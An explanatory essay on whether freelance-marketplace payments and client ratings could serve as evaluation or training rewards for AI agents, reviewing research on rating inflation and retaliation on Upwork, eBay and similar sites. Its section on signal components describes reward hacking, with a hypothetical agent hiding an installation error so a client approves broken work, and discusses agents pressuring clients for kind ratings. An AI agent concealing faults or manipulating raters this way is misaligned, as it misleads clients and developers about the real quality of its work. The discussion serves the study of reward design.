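# Payments and client ratings from freelance marketplaces as reward signals for AI agents

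## How a freelance job produces signals, and what would make them sound

Online labor platforms are websites where people and firms hire freelancers for work they can deliver online, such as translation, data entry, design and software. Upwork is one of the largest. These platforms connect clients (the people or firms that post jobs) with freelancers, hold the money while the job is under way, and record whether the client accepted the work, what the client paid and how the client rated the freelancer.

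Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, need evaluation signals to measure or compare agents and reward signals to train them. In training, a reward signal makes the behavior that earned it more likely. If an AI agent did a freelance job, the client's payment or rating could in principle serve as either kind of signal. Whether it could do so safely depends on how the payment or rating is determined and how much of it reflects the work.

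### From posting to rating

Suppose a small firm needs someone to install graphics card drivers on its server so it can run machine-learning software. It posts the job at a fixed price of $200. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes typical Upwork posts as a short summary plus concrete demands about file formats, quantities, tools and deadlines. In one post, the client asked for "6 advantages and 3 disadvantages, <42 characters each".

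Workers bid, and the client hires one of them. The hire is a kind of signal, but it reflects the client's guess about work that hasn't been done yet, and price influences that guess. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, measured how well workers' profiles and hourly rates predicted client demand on Upwork. After the release of ChatGPT, price became more important in the job categories more exposed to AI, while the skills and experience in workers' profiles became less important.

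Before work starts, the client pays into escrow, where the platform holds the money until the client approves the work or a deadline passes. According to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*, the client can fund the whole contract or only its first milestone, a stage of the job with its own price. The minimum is $5.

The worker delivers by pressing a submit button, and the client then has 14 days to respond. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* lists four possible outcomes. The client can approve the work and release the agreed sum, or less, or more. The client can request changes, and a new 14-day period starts when the worker resubmits. The client can ask for a refund, which the worker has seven days to grant or dispute. If the client does nothing, the platform releases the money after 14 days. Upwork's *Review and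 pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones* treats the lack of a response as approval.

So "paid in full" covers both the client who tested the server and the client who never logged in. The amount is also less informative than it looks, because the two sides agreed on it before the work began. A $2,000 contract is a bigger job than a $200 one, but the higher price doesn't mean the work was done better. Changes from the agreed price, such as a bonus, a reduced payment, or a refund, are more informative.

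Payment disputes often end without anyone examining the work. According to Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*, a client who does not answer within five days loses the money to the worker. If the client does answer, Upwork reviews both sides' accounts and proposes a resolution that either side can reject. The dispute can then go to an outside arbitrator, whose fee the two sides usually split. If both decline arbitration, Upwork releases the money to the client. If only one side pays the fee, Upwork releases the money to that side. The outcome of a dispute over a $200 job may therefore depend on who thought the fee worth paying. Dee S (2024), a client writing on Upwork's forum, quoted a mediator as saying that the release conditions allow no "judgment call based on the quality or completeness of work". This is one client's account of one message about an hourly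 job, but it fits the published rules, under which only the arbitrator can impose a decision.

When the contract ends, the client publicly rates the worker from one to five stars and can add comments. Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract* describes the process as double-blind, meaning neither side can read the other's review until both have written one or 14 days have passed. If the worker refunds the whole payment, the review stays off the worker's profile, but the feedback still counts toward the Job Success Score. Upwork calculates that score, a percentage, from client feedback, the reasons contracts ended and long-term client relationships. It gives more weight to jobs with higher earnings and ignores feedback from clients it has flagged as hard to work with. It calculates the score over 6, 12 and 24 months and shows the best of the three on the worker's profile.

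Upwork also used to ask clients for a private rating, from 0 to 10, of how likely they were to recommend the freelancer. The rating did not appear on the freelancer's profile. Upwork has since dropped the question, saying that users found it confusing. Clients can now write a private note instead, but the freelancer can read it and it does not affect the score. Research on Upwork's private ratings is therefore about a signal the platform no longer collects.

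| Record | What it shows | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | The client expected good work for the price | Client, before any work exists |
| Amount paid | Mostly the price agreed beforehand | Client and worker; the client can change it at release |
| Active approval | The client was willing to let the money go | Client |
| Automatic release | No objection came within 14 days | Platform rule |
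| Refund | The money went back to the client | Worker, or the outcome of a dispute |
| Dispute outcome | Which side got the money | Both sides, a missed deadline or an arbitrator |
| Public rating | What the client will state in the open | Client |
| Private rating (discontinued) | What the client told the platform alone | Client |
| Job Success Score | A weighted summary of past contracts | Upwork's formula |

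### Why the records are attractive

Researchers usually write the tasks they test AI systems on, but a freelance job exists because someone wanted something done and was ready to pay for it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, used the marketplace to track how demand for freelance work shifts as AI use grows. Several groups have also built benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from Upwork jobs.

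A client who approves the server job also gives up a claim on $200 and so has a reason to check the work first, whereas a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer takes only a click. This is a good reason to trust active approval and bonuses, but it does little to support automatic release. It hardly applies to star ratings, which take no more effort than a thumbs-up once the client has paid.

Freelance jobs also cover a wide range of work. The jobs that Yi and colleagues collected fall into eight categories, from accounting to engineering to translation, and Upwork draws its hiring reports from more than a million US job posts a year. Clients keep posting new jobs, which makes the tasks harder to memorize than those in a fixed benchmark, whose questions and answers can leak into a model's training text. The usable range is narrower than the market, however. Yi and colleagues kept only fixed-price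 jobs with a single milestone and clear requirements, and most of those were simple.

### From measuring to training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a score. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. The adjustment depends on the score, regardless of the reason for it, so if an attempt scored well because the client was in a hurry, the procedure still reinforces whatever the agent did that time.

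A signal that is good enough for evaluating an agent can still fail when used to train it. Evaluation doesn't change the agent's behavior, so the signal only has to be roughly accurate on ordinary work, and random errors average out over enough jobs. Training shifts the behavior toward whatever the signal overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, gives a small numerical example in which a system produces three kinds of output and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score for some irrelevant feature.

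| Output | Share before training | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with true quality before training, but the worst output, C, has the highest reward. If training pushes the system all the way to C, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40. The reward would have been decent if it had only been used to measure the system, because C was too rare before training to matter.

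Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. The measure was useful because it moved together with something people cared about, but pressure on the measure alone favors every way of raising it, including ways that don't serve the original aim. In AI training, raising the reward signal without raising the value it stands for is called reward hacking.

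The effect also appears outside toy examples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on reward models, which are networks that predict human judgments and stand in for them during training. Optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance, as measured by a stronger model. The same happened with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A firm that ran fifty agents on a marketplace and kept the best-rated one would be applying some of the same optimization pressure, even if it regarded the ratings as evaluation only.

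### Four parts of a signal

What exactly could an agent push on? It helps to write a client's report as a sum:

signal = visible value + client leniency + worker's influence + noise

Visible value is what the work seems to be worth to the client, given what the client can see when judging it. Client leniency is the client's tendency to rate or accept the same work more generously than other clients do. The worker's influence is anything the worker does to change the report without changing the client's opinion of the work, such as pleading for five stars or threatening a bad review in return. Noise is everything else, such as a misclick or a bad mood. For a yes-or-no record like acceptance, the sum is better read as a score that must reach some threshold before the client says yes.

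On a marketplace, one worker usually does each job once, for one client, so the difference between two ratings reflects differences between the clients as well as differences in the work. In a laboratory, one judge can score several attempts at the same task, so the judge's leniency cancels out when the attempts are compared.

The sum leaves out true value because clients cannot report what they do not know. In the server example, the installation fails, and the agent can either leave the error message in the log or redirect it to where the operating system discards it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes nearly the same case, in which an agent runs commands to install graphics drivers, both of its attempts contain an error, and the human who compares the logs prefers the one without the message. If a working installation is worth $300 to the firm and a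 broken one is worth nothing, then leaving the message in the log makes both visible and true value zero, and the client asks for changes. Hiding the message raises visible value to nearly $300 while true value stays at zero. If the firm does not need the graphics card until next month, the 14 days run out and the worker collects $200 and a five-star rating. Leniency, influence and noise played no part in that rating, which was the client's honest opinion of what was on the screen.

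Lang and colleagues call an increase in this kind of overestimate "deceptive inflation". They use "overjustification" for cases where the agent gives up something of real value to make a good impression, for example by doing extra work whose only use is to look thorough. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if training on such feedback settles on a policy worse than the best available one, that policy shows at least one of the two.

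### Three tests

Whether a signal is sound depends on its use, and three tests cover the uses at issue:

1. Tracking: the signal rises and falls with true value for the way the agent behaves now.
2. Pressure: it still does so after training has optimized the agent for it.
3. Cost: influencing the client's report costs the agent more than doing the work.

Tracking is enough for evaluation as long as the agent has had no chance to adapt to the score, but training needs all three. This matters in practice because developers have begun to train on live user behavior, as with Cursor's coding agent.

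The tests of tracking and pressure follow a definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and under this definition it must correlate with true reward under some starting behavior. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic in a simulator. With typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. After training optimized the cars for the proxy, the correlation broke down and true reward fell below its starting level. *Correlated Proxies* uses the term "reward hacking" only when this happens, which is stricter than common usage.

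They also prove that a penalty for departing from the starting behavior can protect true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a lighter penalty. It is therefore worth measuring how well a signal tracks the true value of the work, even for someone who intends to train on it. But the starting behavior in freelance records is that of human freelancers, and an agent may behave differently even before it is trained on ratings. Someone who can establish what the work was really worth would have to check the correlation again on the agent's own jobs.

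Whether influencing a rating is easier than earning it depends on the method of influence as much as on the platform. Refunding the server job to keep a bad review off the profile costs the worker $200, probably more than fixing the installation would. Begging the client for five stars is somewhat embarrassing for a human but takes an agent almost no effort. Upwork's *Give Feedback* forbids gifts in exchange for good reviews, schemes to boost one another's scores, and threats, but a ban makes these methods riskier only to the extent that the platform catches offenders. The difficulty of the job also matters. An agent that cannot install the drivers at all cannot earn a good rating honestly, so even an expensive way of influencing the client may be its easiest way to get one.

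## Ratings on a large freelance platform, 2007 to 2016: how scores rose as standards fell

Ratings can drift away from the value of the work even when nobody is training an AI agent on them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) followed the public ratings that clients gave workers on one large freelance platform for almost a decade. The average rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with five stars rose from 33% to 85%, while the share with about three stars or less fell from nearly 30% to almost zero.

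Filippas and colleagues do not name the platform, but its private 0-to-10 rating matches the one Upwork has since dropped. The public rating was a weighted average of six scores. Skills and quality of work counted for 20% each, and availability, adherence to schedule, communication and cooperation for 15% each. So 60% of the rating came from things an AI agent might do well regardless of the quality of its work. An agent that got five stars on those four scores and three on skills and quality would average 4.2.

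Filippas and colleagues found the same rise among clients rating their first worker, workers on their first job, jobs under $100, jobs over $1,000, and client-worker pairs who had never worked together. A change in who used the platform therefore doesn't explain the rise. Average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces: a competing freelance platform, a home-sharing site, a rental site for durable goods, and a service marketplace.

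### Happier clients or lower standards?

Ratings may have risen because the work got better, search tools improved, bad workers left, or prices fell. Reputation inflation, a rise in ratings caused by falling standards, would produce the same curve. To tell whether standards had fallen, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of the same clients' satisfaction that was less likely to drift.

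Private ratings are one piece of evidence that standards fell. From April 2013 the platform asked clients whether they would hire the worker again, and told them that neither the worker nor other clients would see the answer. In June 2014 it switched this question to a 0-to-10 scale. Over the next nine months the average private rating fell while the average public rating for the same contracts rose slightly. A December 2020 revision of *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points at the end of that period. Better work can't easily explain this, since the same clients gave both ratings for the same jobs.

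The second measure was the text of clients' reviews, which covers the platform's whole history. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter in their data, so that it learned to predict star ratings from the words clients used at that time. They then ran it on all the later reviews. The actual quarterly average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the text reached only 4.25. Filippas and colleagues attribute the difference of about 0.61 stars, or 67.7% of the rise, to falling standards.

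Clients gave higher ratings in 2015 than in 2008 even when they wrote the same sentence about the work. Those who called it "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Across 7,300 pairs of matching sentences, the 2015 ratings were 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the 0.21-star rise in ratings between those years.

The estimated share of the rise in scores due to inflation changed a good deal between versions of the paper. The earliest version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), gave a figure of "at least 35-45%".

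| Version | Program trained on earliest reviews | Program trained on 2008 reviews | Identical or near-identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 working paper | 36% | 48% | about 30% |
| 2019 working paper | 67.7% | 56.6% | 52.3% |
| 2020 revision | 67.7% | 56.6% | no percentage |

The abstract of the journal version of *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes "much of" the increase to inflation, without giving a percentage. This wording is safer than a single figure because the same method, with the same number of training reviews, gave 36% in one version of the paper and 67.7% in another. The later versions leave out contracts worth $10 or less, which may account for some of the difference.

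Filippas and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because the language of reviews can inflate too. One client called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development!" They also found that the tone of reviews was improving while private ratings fell. But the figures could also be too high. Short reviews are a noisy measure of how clients felt, so a program that predicts ratings from them will give predictions close to the average in its training data. If clients had become much happier, the predicted rating would have risen by less than their satisfaction did, and the method would count the shortfall as inflation. The private ratings don't have this problem, though they cover only nine months. Together the two measures are strong evidence that standards fell, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

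The rise in ratings matters mainly because they also seem to have become worse at separating good workers from bad ones. Filippas and colleagues estimated that differences between workers left 32% of the variation in ratings within a quarter unexplained in 2007, and 70% in 2016. The comparison assumes that workers' abilities stayed equally spread out. On these figures, if the errors in different ratings are independent, about five ratings from 2016 would reveal as much about a worker as one from 2007.

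Rating inflation is harder to correct than price inflation because ratings can't go above five stars. Once 85% of contracts have the top score, adjusting for inflation can't show which were better. If an agent were trained on ratings that averaged 4.85, a five-star attempt would be only 0.15 above average, while a three-star attempt would be 1.85 below it. The agent would learn mostly from the occasional bad rating and very little about the difference between adequate and excellent work.

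### Why unhappy clients give good ratings

Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise to the harm done by bad public ratings. A bad rating lowers the worker's chances of getting jobs or the pay they bring. It also harms the client, because the worker may complain or refuse to help again, or the client may feel guilty. Some dissatisfied clients therefore give good ratings, which raises the average. Future clients compare each worker with that higher average, so a middling score starts to look bad. Three and a half stars was unremarkable in 2007 but stood out by 2016. As giving a middling score does more harm, even fewer clients are willing to do it.

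Because the platform's reviews were double-blind, workers could not retaliate against a bad rating by giving one in return, but they could still ask for a good rating beforehand. In a survey of the platform's clients, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

The formal model is simpler than this account. It has two kinds of workers, two outcomes (the job succeeds or fails) and two ratings (good or bad). Clients rate every success as good. After a failure, a client gives a good rating anyway if

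b ≤ c × Δw

where b is what telling the truth is worth to the client, Δw is the pay the worker loses through a bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss that the client feels. Clients differ in c. The worker's loss depends on how other clients behave:

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

Here θ is the share of good workers, q_H and q_L are the success rates of good and weak workers, k is the share of all jobs that fail, and p is the share of clients who report failures honestly.

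Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to the client and a failed one nothing. Half the workers are good and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. (Filippas and colleagues use these values in one of their plots.) Clients pay what they expect the work to be worth. If everyone rates honestly, a worker whose last rating was good earns $68 for the next job and a worker whose last rating was bad earns $32, so a bad rating costs the worker $36.

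Now suppose honesty is worth $9 to every client, and the fraction c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a bad rating costs the worker $36, a client who feels half of that loss gives a good rating to a failed job, because $18 of discomfort outweighs the $9 value of honesty. A client who feels a tenth of the loss has only $3.60 of discomfort and reports the failure. As more clients inflate their ratings, a good rating means less and earns the worker less, so a bad one also costs the worker less. The market settles when 40% of clients report failures honestly and a bad rating costs $22.50. Half of all jobs still fail, but the share of good ratings has risen from 50% to 80%.

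So in the basic model, a bad rating harms a worker less as ratings inflate, which is the opposite of the verbal account. An appendix to the 2020 revision addresses this by adding a third outcome, a disaster that only weak workers cause and that clients always report. Once clients excuse every ordinary failure, a bad rating can only mean a disaster. With the success rates above, the chance that a badly rated worker is actually a good one falls from 20% to zero. The spiral therefore depends on clients staying honest about the worst jobs. The platform's data suggest that many do, since one star was the most common public rating from clients who said privately that they would definitely not rehire the worker.

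### What happened when private ratings became public

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private ratings to compute a new score and show it on workers' profiles. It updated the score only after a worker had received five new ratings, so that the worker couldn't normally tell which client had given which rating. The change let Filippas and colleagues test their explanation. If clients had been generous in public only because they feared the worker's reaction, private ratings should have stayed candid, but if they didn't want to hurt the worker, private ratings should have started to rise.

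Private ratings rose after the change. For comparison, Filippas and colleagues again used a program trained on written reviews, this time to predict the private rating. Actual and predicted ratings had moved together before the change, but the predicted ratings did not rise afterwards. In their preferred analysis, which covers 537,640 contracts and compares each client's ratings before and after, the gap widened immediately by about 0.07 points on the ten-point scale and then by another 0.011 points a month, reaching roughly 0.2 points after a year.

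This is a small change, and private ratings were already high, averaging about 9.1. The 2019 paper extended the monthly trend in a straight line, which would bring the average to 10 in about seven years. The 2020 revision sensibly omits this projection, since public ratings had risen quickly at first and then leveled off. The experiment shows that private ratings began to inflate soon after they started to matter to workers.

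The reason is less certain. Filippas and colleagues favor guilt as the explanation, because batching the ratings made it hard for workers to retaliate. But in the 2020 revision they also suggest that workers may have begun telling clients how much the private rating now mattered. Clients might then have felt more pressure, or only learned how much harm a low score could do.

Either explanation is a problem for a developer who hopes to train on private ratings because they are more honest. Clients were candid when they believed the platform would keep their answers for its own evaluation. If a developer told them that each answer would shape an agent's future, the answers would have consequences again. The ratings might stay candid if clients didn't care what happened to the agent, or if the developer didn't tell them, but then the developer would be getting honest answers by hiding how they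 are used.

### What a reward for four stars would pay for

Between April 2013 and June 2014, the platform still asked clients privately whether they would hire the worker again, and many clients gave public ratings that didn't match their private answers. Filippas and colleagues report the public ratings for each private answer in bins a quarter of a star wide. In the table, "about four stars or more" means above 3.75 and "top bin" means above 4.75.

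| Private answer: hire again? | Share of clients | Gave about four stars or more | Gave a rating in the top bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 when the client gives about four stars or more, and 0 otherwise. Out of 1,000 rated jobs, 149 have clients who would probably or definitely not hire again. About 58 of the 83 "probably not" clients and about 19 of the 66 "definitely not" clients give four stars or more, so the agent gets the reward on about 76 of the 149 jobs, or 51%. If the developer rewards only ratings in the top bin, the agent gets the reward on about 39 of the 149, or 26%.

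The ratings still have some use for measurement. The other 851 clients give about four stars or more 99% of the time, and a top-bin rating 90% of the time. An agent with fewer dissatisfied clients than another would have better ratings on average if their clients were equally lenient. If 5% of one agent's clients were dissatisfied and 15% of another's, the first would get top-bin ratings on about 87% of its jobs and the second on about 80%. Detecting that difference reliably would take a few hundred jobs per agent.

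They also don't show that training on the ratings would make an agent worse. If the agent's actions didn't affect clients' politeness, a dissatisfied client would still give an average reward of 0.51 and a satisfied one 0.99. Training would push toward satisfying clients, only more slowly than if clients rated honestly. The danger is that the agent might influence their politeness. It can raise the average reward on those 149 jobs from 0.51 to 0.99 by doing work that satisfies the clients, or to 1 by leaving the work as it is and getting the remaining dissatisfied clients to be as kind as the others. These rewards are nearly the same, so training would favor whichever approach the agent found easier.

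The table covers only jobs with a public rating, and the 2017 version found that clients with a low private opinion were much more likely to leave no public rating. A developer who treated a missing rating as zero would therefore reward fewer than half of the unsatisfactory jobs. Dropping unrated jobs instead would remove many of the failures from the data. The private answer also doesn't reflect faults the client hasn't noticed, such as the hidden driver error.

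### Words instead of stars

In a randomized experiment on an online labor market, Garg and Johari tested whether a different rating form could get more honest answers (*Designing Informative Rating Systems*, 2019). Over 90 days, 66,755 clients each saw one of seven versions of a rating question, one with a numeric scale and six with verbal scales. According to Stanford Engineering, one verbal scale ranged from "terrible" and "mediocre" to "phenomenal" and "best possible!" Another asked how the worker compared with the client's expectations, and its top answer was "beyond what I could have expected".

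When clients rated with numbers, 80.6% of ratings were the top mark. On the verbal scales, at most 35.8% were, and at least half of the workers received the verbal equivalent of two, three or four stars. Garg and Johari assigned the versions at random, so the work was about equally good in every group and the difference came from the rating form. They suspect that many people find it painful to give a harsh or even a lukewarm review. A client who wants to be kind can give decent work five stars, but on the verbal scale would have to call it the best possible, which is plainly untrue.

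One of the verbal versions also told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, but this changed little. If guilt is the main cause of generous ratings, the reassurance should have made clients noticeably harsher. Clients may have skipped over it or not believed it, or the verbal scale may have already removed most of the generosity.

Garg and Johari saw no inflation during the 90 days and left open whether the improvement would last. A test that short could easily miss inflation. At the monthly pace at which private ratings rose after March 2015, three months would add only about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. The written reviews in *Reputation Inflation* are better evidence because they cover nearly ten years, and over that time words seem to have inflated more slowly than stars. But the platform didn't average reviews or show them when clients first looked through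 candidates, so a critical sentence did less damage than a low score. If a platform turned "mediocre" into a number on the worker's profile, clients would have the same reason to avoid the word as they had to avoid three stars.

Filippas and colleagues discuss other fixes without testing them. They think adding more stars or categories would help only for a while. A platform could also make honesty more rewarding, as the review site Yelp does with badges for its top reviewers, or limit how many top marks each client can give. The US Army sets such a limit in officer evaluations, where a senior rater can call no more than half of the officers "most qualified", but a client who hires one worker at a time has no group to rank. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that fixing one distortion often makes another worse. For instance, strict checks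 on who can leave a review reduce fakes but also reduce the total number of reviews, which makes the average noisier.

A developer running its own evaluation is better placed than a marketplace to use a verbal scale and keep the results off any profile. The Garg and Johari experiment supports doing so, at least for evaluations that last a few months.

### Would clients spare an AI agent?

Clients gave all of these ratings to human workers, whose income depended on them. It is unclear whether clients would be as reluctant to harm an AI agent with a low rating, and the evidence is indirect.

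Clients may rate an agent more candidly than they rate freelancers if they think of it as software. Filippas and colleagues note that average ratings for products, such as films or goods on Amazon, tend to be lower and more spread out, and in some cases fall over time. They attribute this to the fact that no person suffers from a bad product rating.

However, a small reminder that a rating affects someone may be enough to change this. Filippas and colleagues cite research by Proserpio and Zervas on a travel site, where fewer users left bad reviews once hotels began replying to reviews, although the hotels hadn't improved. One possible reason is that the replies showed reviewers that a real person was affected. An agent that chats with the client throughout the job, apologizes for mistakes and thanks the client at the end might have a similar effect. So might knowing that a small firm runs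 the agent and depends on the agent's ratings for business.

Whether clients spare AI agents from bad ratings, as they may spare people, matters even to a developer who only wants to compare the two. If clients spare only people, an agent will get lower ratings than a freelancer for identical work. If they spare both, many failures by both will be missing from the ratings. A trial could settle the question by giving clients the same finished work and telling a random half of them that an AI agent had done it.

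## Retaliation and silence on eBay and Airbnb

On the freelance platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, double-blind reviews kept workers from retaliating against a bad rating with one of their own. Sellers on eBay could retaliate this way until the site changed its rules in 2007 and 2008. Before then, the buyer and seller could rate each other positive, neutral or negative after each sale, and each rating appeared on the site immediately. Although eBay buyers purchase goods rather than labor, they are in much the same position as clients who hire freelancers, because they pay first and then find out whether they got what the seller promised.

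### How sellers answered bad ratings

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers in particular tended to wait for the buyer to go first. They left feedback 87.4% of the time when the buyer had already done so, and 51.4% when the buyer had not. The difference was much smaller for buyers, at 74.1% and 68.4%.

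The order of rating also affected the ratings themselves. Bolton and colleagues measured the agreement between the two sides' ratings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Some agreement is natural because a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides, but that would produce about the same agreement whoever rated first.

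Sellers also retaliated quickly. When a seller gave a negative rating after the buyer had given one, the median delay was 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days when the buyer's rating had been positive.

Both sides left a bad rating in less than 1.2% of the transactions that both had rated, but the threat of retaliation did more damage than retaliation itself. Suppose a buyer receives a scratched lamp. An honest negative rating would help future buyers but do little for this one, and the seller could respond with a negative rating. That could also hurt the buyer's reputation as a seller, because eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score, and about 65% of traders had both bought and sold. The buyer could avoid the risk by saying nothing, giving a positive rating anyway, or waiting for the seller to rate first. Some did wait. When the buyer complained and the seller's rating was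 positive, the buyer had rated second more than 70% of the time.

Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. For every 100 transactions, roughly 70 buyers left feedback, and only about two of them left a neutral or negative rating. If the estimate is right, about 19 of the 21 dissatisfied buyers either left no rating or left a positive one. This is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because the estimate rests on assumptions about why people don't rate, and mild dissatisfaction may not deserve a negative rating.

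Trading ratings also led buyers to rate many good transactions that they might otherwise have left unrated. Sellers often wrote to buyers after a smooth sale to say they had left positive feedback, or would once the buyer had. A redesign that stopped all reciprocity could therefore have reduced positive ratings as well as retaliation.

### Blind and one-sided ratings

eBay considered two remedies, with Bolton and colleagues as advisers. One was double-blind rating, as on Upwork. The other was one-sided rating, in which only the buyer rates, so the seller has no rating to retaliate with. The proposal for eBay kept the old two-way ratings and added a one-sided one that the seller would see only as part of an average.

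RentACoder, a site where clients hired programmers, had already made the first change in 2005, and is the closest of these cases to freelance work by AI agents. Across 192,392 transactions, the monthly correlation between clients' and programmers' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 before the change to 0.21 after it, which shows that the two sides had been responding to each other's ratings. But the average rating did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings than before. If fear of retaliation had been hiding much dissatisfaction, the average should have fallen. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, ratings were double-blind and 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with less than 2% on the American and German sites. However, double-blind ratings may not explain this difference, because Brazilian buyers may have had worse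 deliveries or different rating habits.

Bolton and colleagues compared the two designs under equal conditions in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good worth between 100 and 300 units to them, and the winner paid automatically. The seller then chose the quality, from 0 to 100%, and each percentage point cost the seller one unit. If a buyer who valued the good at 200 had paid 150, a seller who delivered full quality would earn 50 and the buyer would gain 50. At 60% quality, the seller would earn 90 and the buyer would lose 30. Because buyers could not cheat, sellers had no honest reason to rate them negatively.

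| Result | Open two-way ratings | Double-blind ratings | Open ratings plus a hidden one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left feedback | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Agreement between the two sides' two-way ratings (tau) | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of at least 90% quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
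| Gain in total value from trade over open ratings | – | 16% (not statistically significant) | 27% |

Under both redesigns, buyers who left feedback were about eight percentage points more likely to give a neutral or negative two-way rating than under the open system, for the same quality and price. The change came almost entirely from goods of middling quality, between 40% and 99%. Buyers gave very bad goods negative ratings and perfect ones positive ratings under all three systems. So fear of retaliation mostly kept buyers from reporting mediocre work, which a developer would most need ratings to detect because outright failures are easier to notice in other ways.

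eBay chose the hidden one-sided rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now also give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. Many buyers used the new ratings to say what they would not say openly. Among those whose detailed ratings averaged one star, about 15% still gave the seller a positive two-way rating, and among those who averaged two stars, 30% did.

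This protected buyers well. When a buyer gave a one-star average but a positive open rating, the seller gave the buyer a negative rating 0.4% of the time. When the open rating was also negative, the seller did so 46.8% of the time. The gap shows that sellers rarely worked out who had given the low stars, but it doesn't measure the effect of hiding the stars alone, because a seller who has just received a positive rating has little reason to retaliate.

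In 2008 eBay made its rating system effectively one-sided, so sellers could no longer retaliate. The economist Maryam Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved afterward, but eBay changed other rules in the same period, including the one that let traders erase bad ratings.

### Erasing a bad rating by agreement

From 2004 to 2008, an eBay buyer and seller could agree to withdraw the ratings they had given each other. This was meant to reward sellers who fixed problems, for example by replacing a scratched lamp. It also gave sellers a new reason to retaliate, because a seller who had left a negative rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, quote a 2007 advice column that told sellers to answer a negative rating with another before negotiating: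 "It gives you leverage in further negotiations".

Many sellers behaved as the column recommended. In 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007, sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16.2% for sellers who had left no rating. But retaliation did not make the requests more successful, and when the buyer's rating was negative, sellers who had retaliated succeeded less often. Bolton and colleagues suspect that some buyers were angry enough to refuse, even though agreeing would also have removed the rating against them. Or the sellers who retaliated may have been worse at settling disputes.

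About 16% of buyers' negative ratings disappeared within roughly four months. Less than half of all withdrawals went through the mutual procedure, and most of the rest resulted from other rules, such as those on buyers who never paid. Negative ratings fell only from 1.9% to 1.6% of all ratings, but they were so scarce that each one carried much more information than another positive rating.

The eBay records did not show whether sellers had fixed the problem before asking for a withdrawal, so Bolton and colleagues built a second laboratory market. A buyer and a seller each started with 100 units and decided whether to trade. If they traded, the buyer chose whether to pay 100 units, and the seller chose a quality level. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller one unit and was worth three to the buyer. After they rated each other, a buyer who had not paid could still do so, and the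 seller could raise the quality. In half of the markets, they could then agree to withdraw their ratings.

Letting traders withdraw ratings escalated conflicts. Traders used negative ratings strategically, the ratings became less accurate, and people were less trusting and less honest in the trade itself. A seller who expects to bargain away a bad rating later has less reason to deliver good quality. Buyers who refused such bargains, even though it left them worse off, limited the harm. The problem also largely disappeared when only sellers could cheat and only buyers could rate, because the seller had no rating to offer in exchange. When eBay abolished the procedure, it said it wanted sellers to attend to buyers' satisfaction "up front, not after an issue arises".

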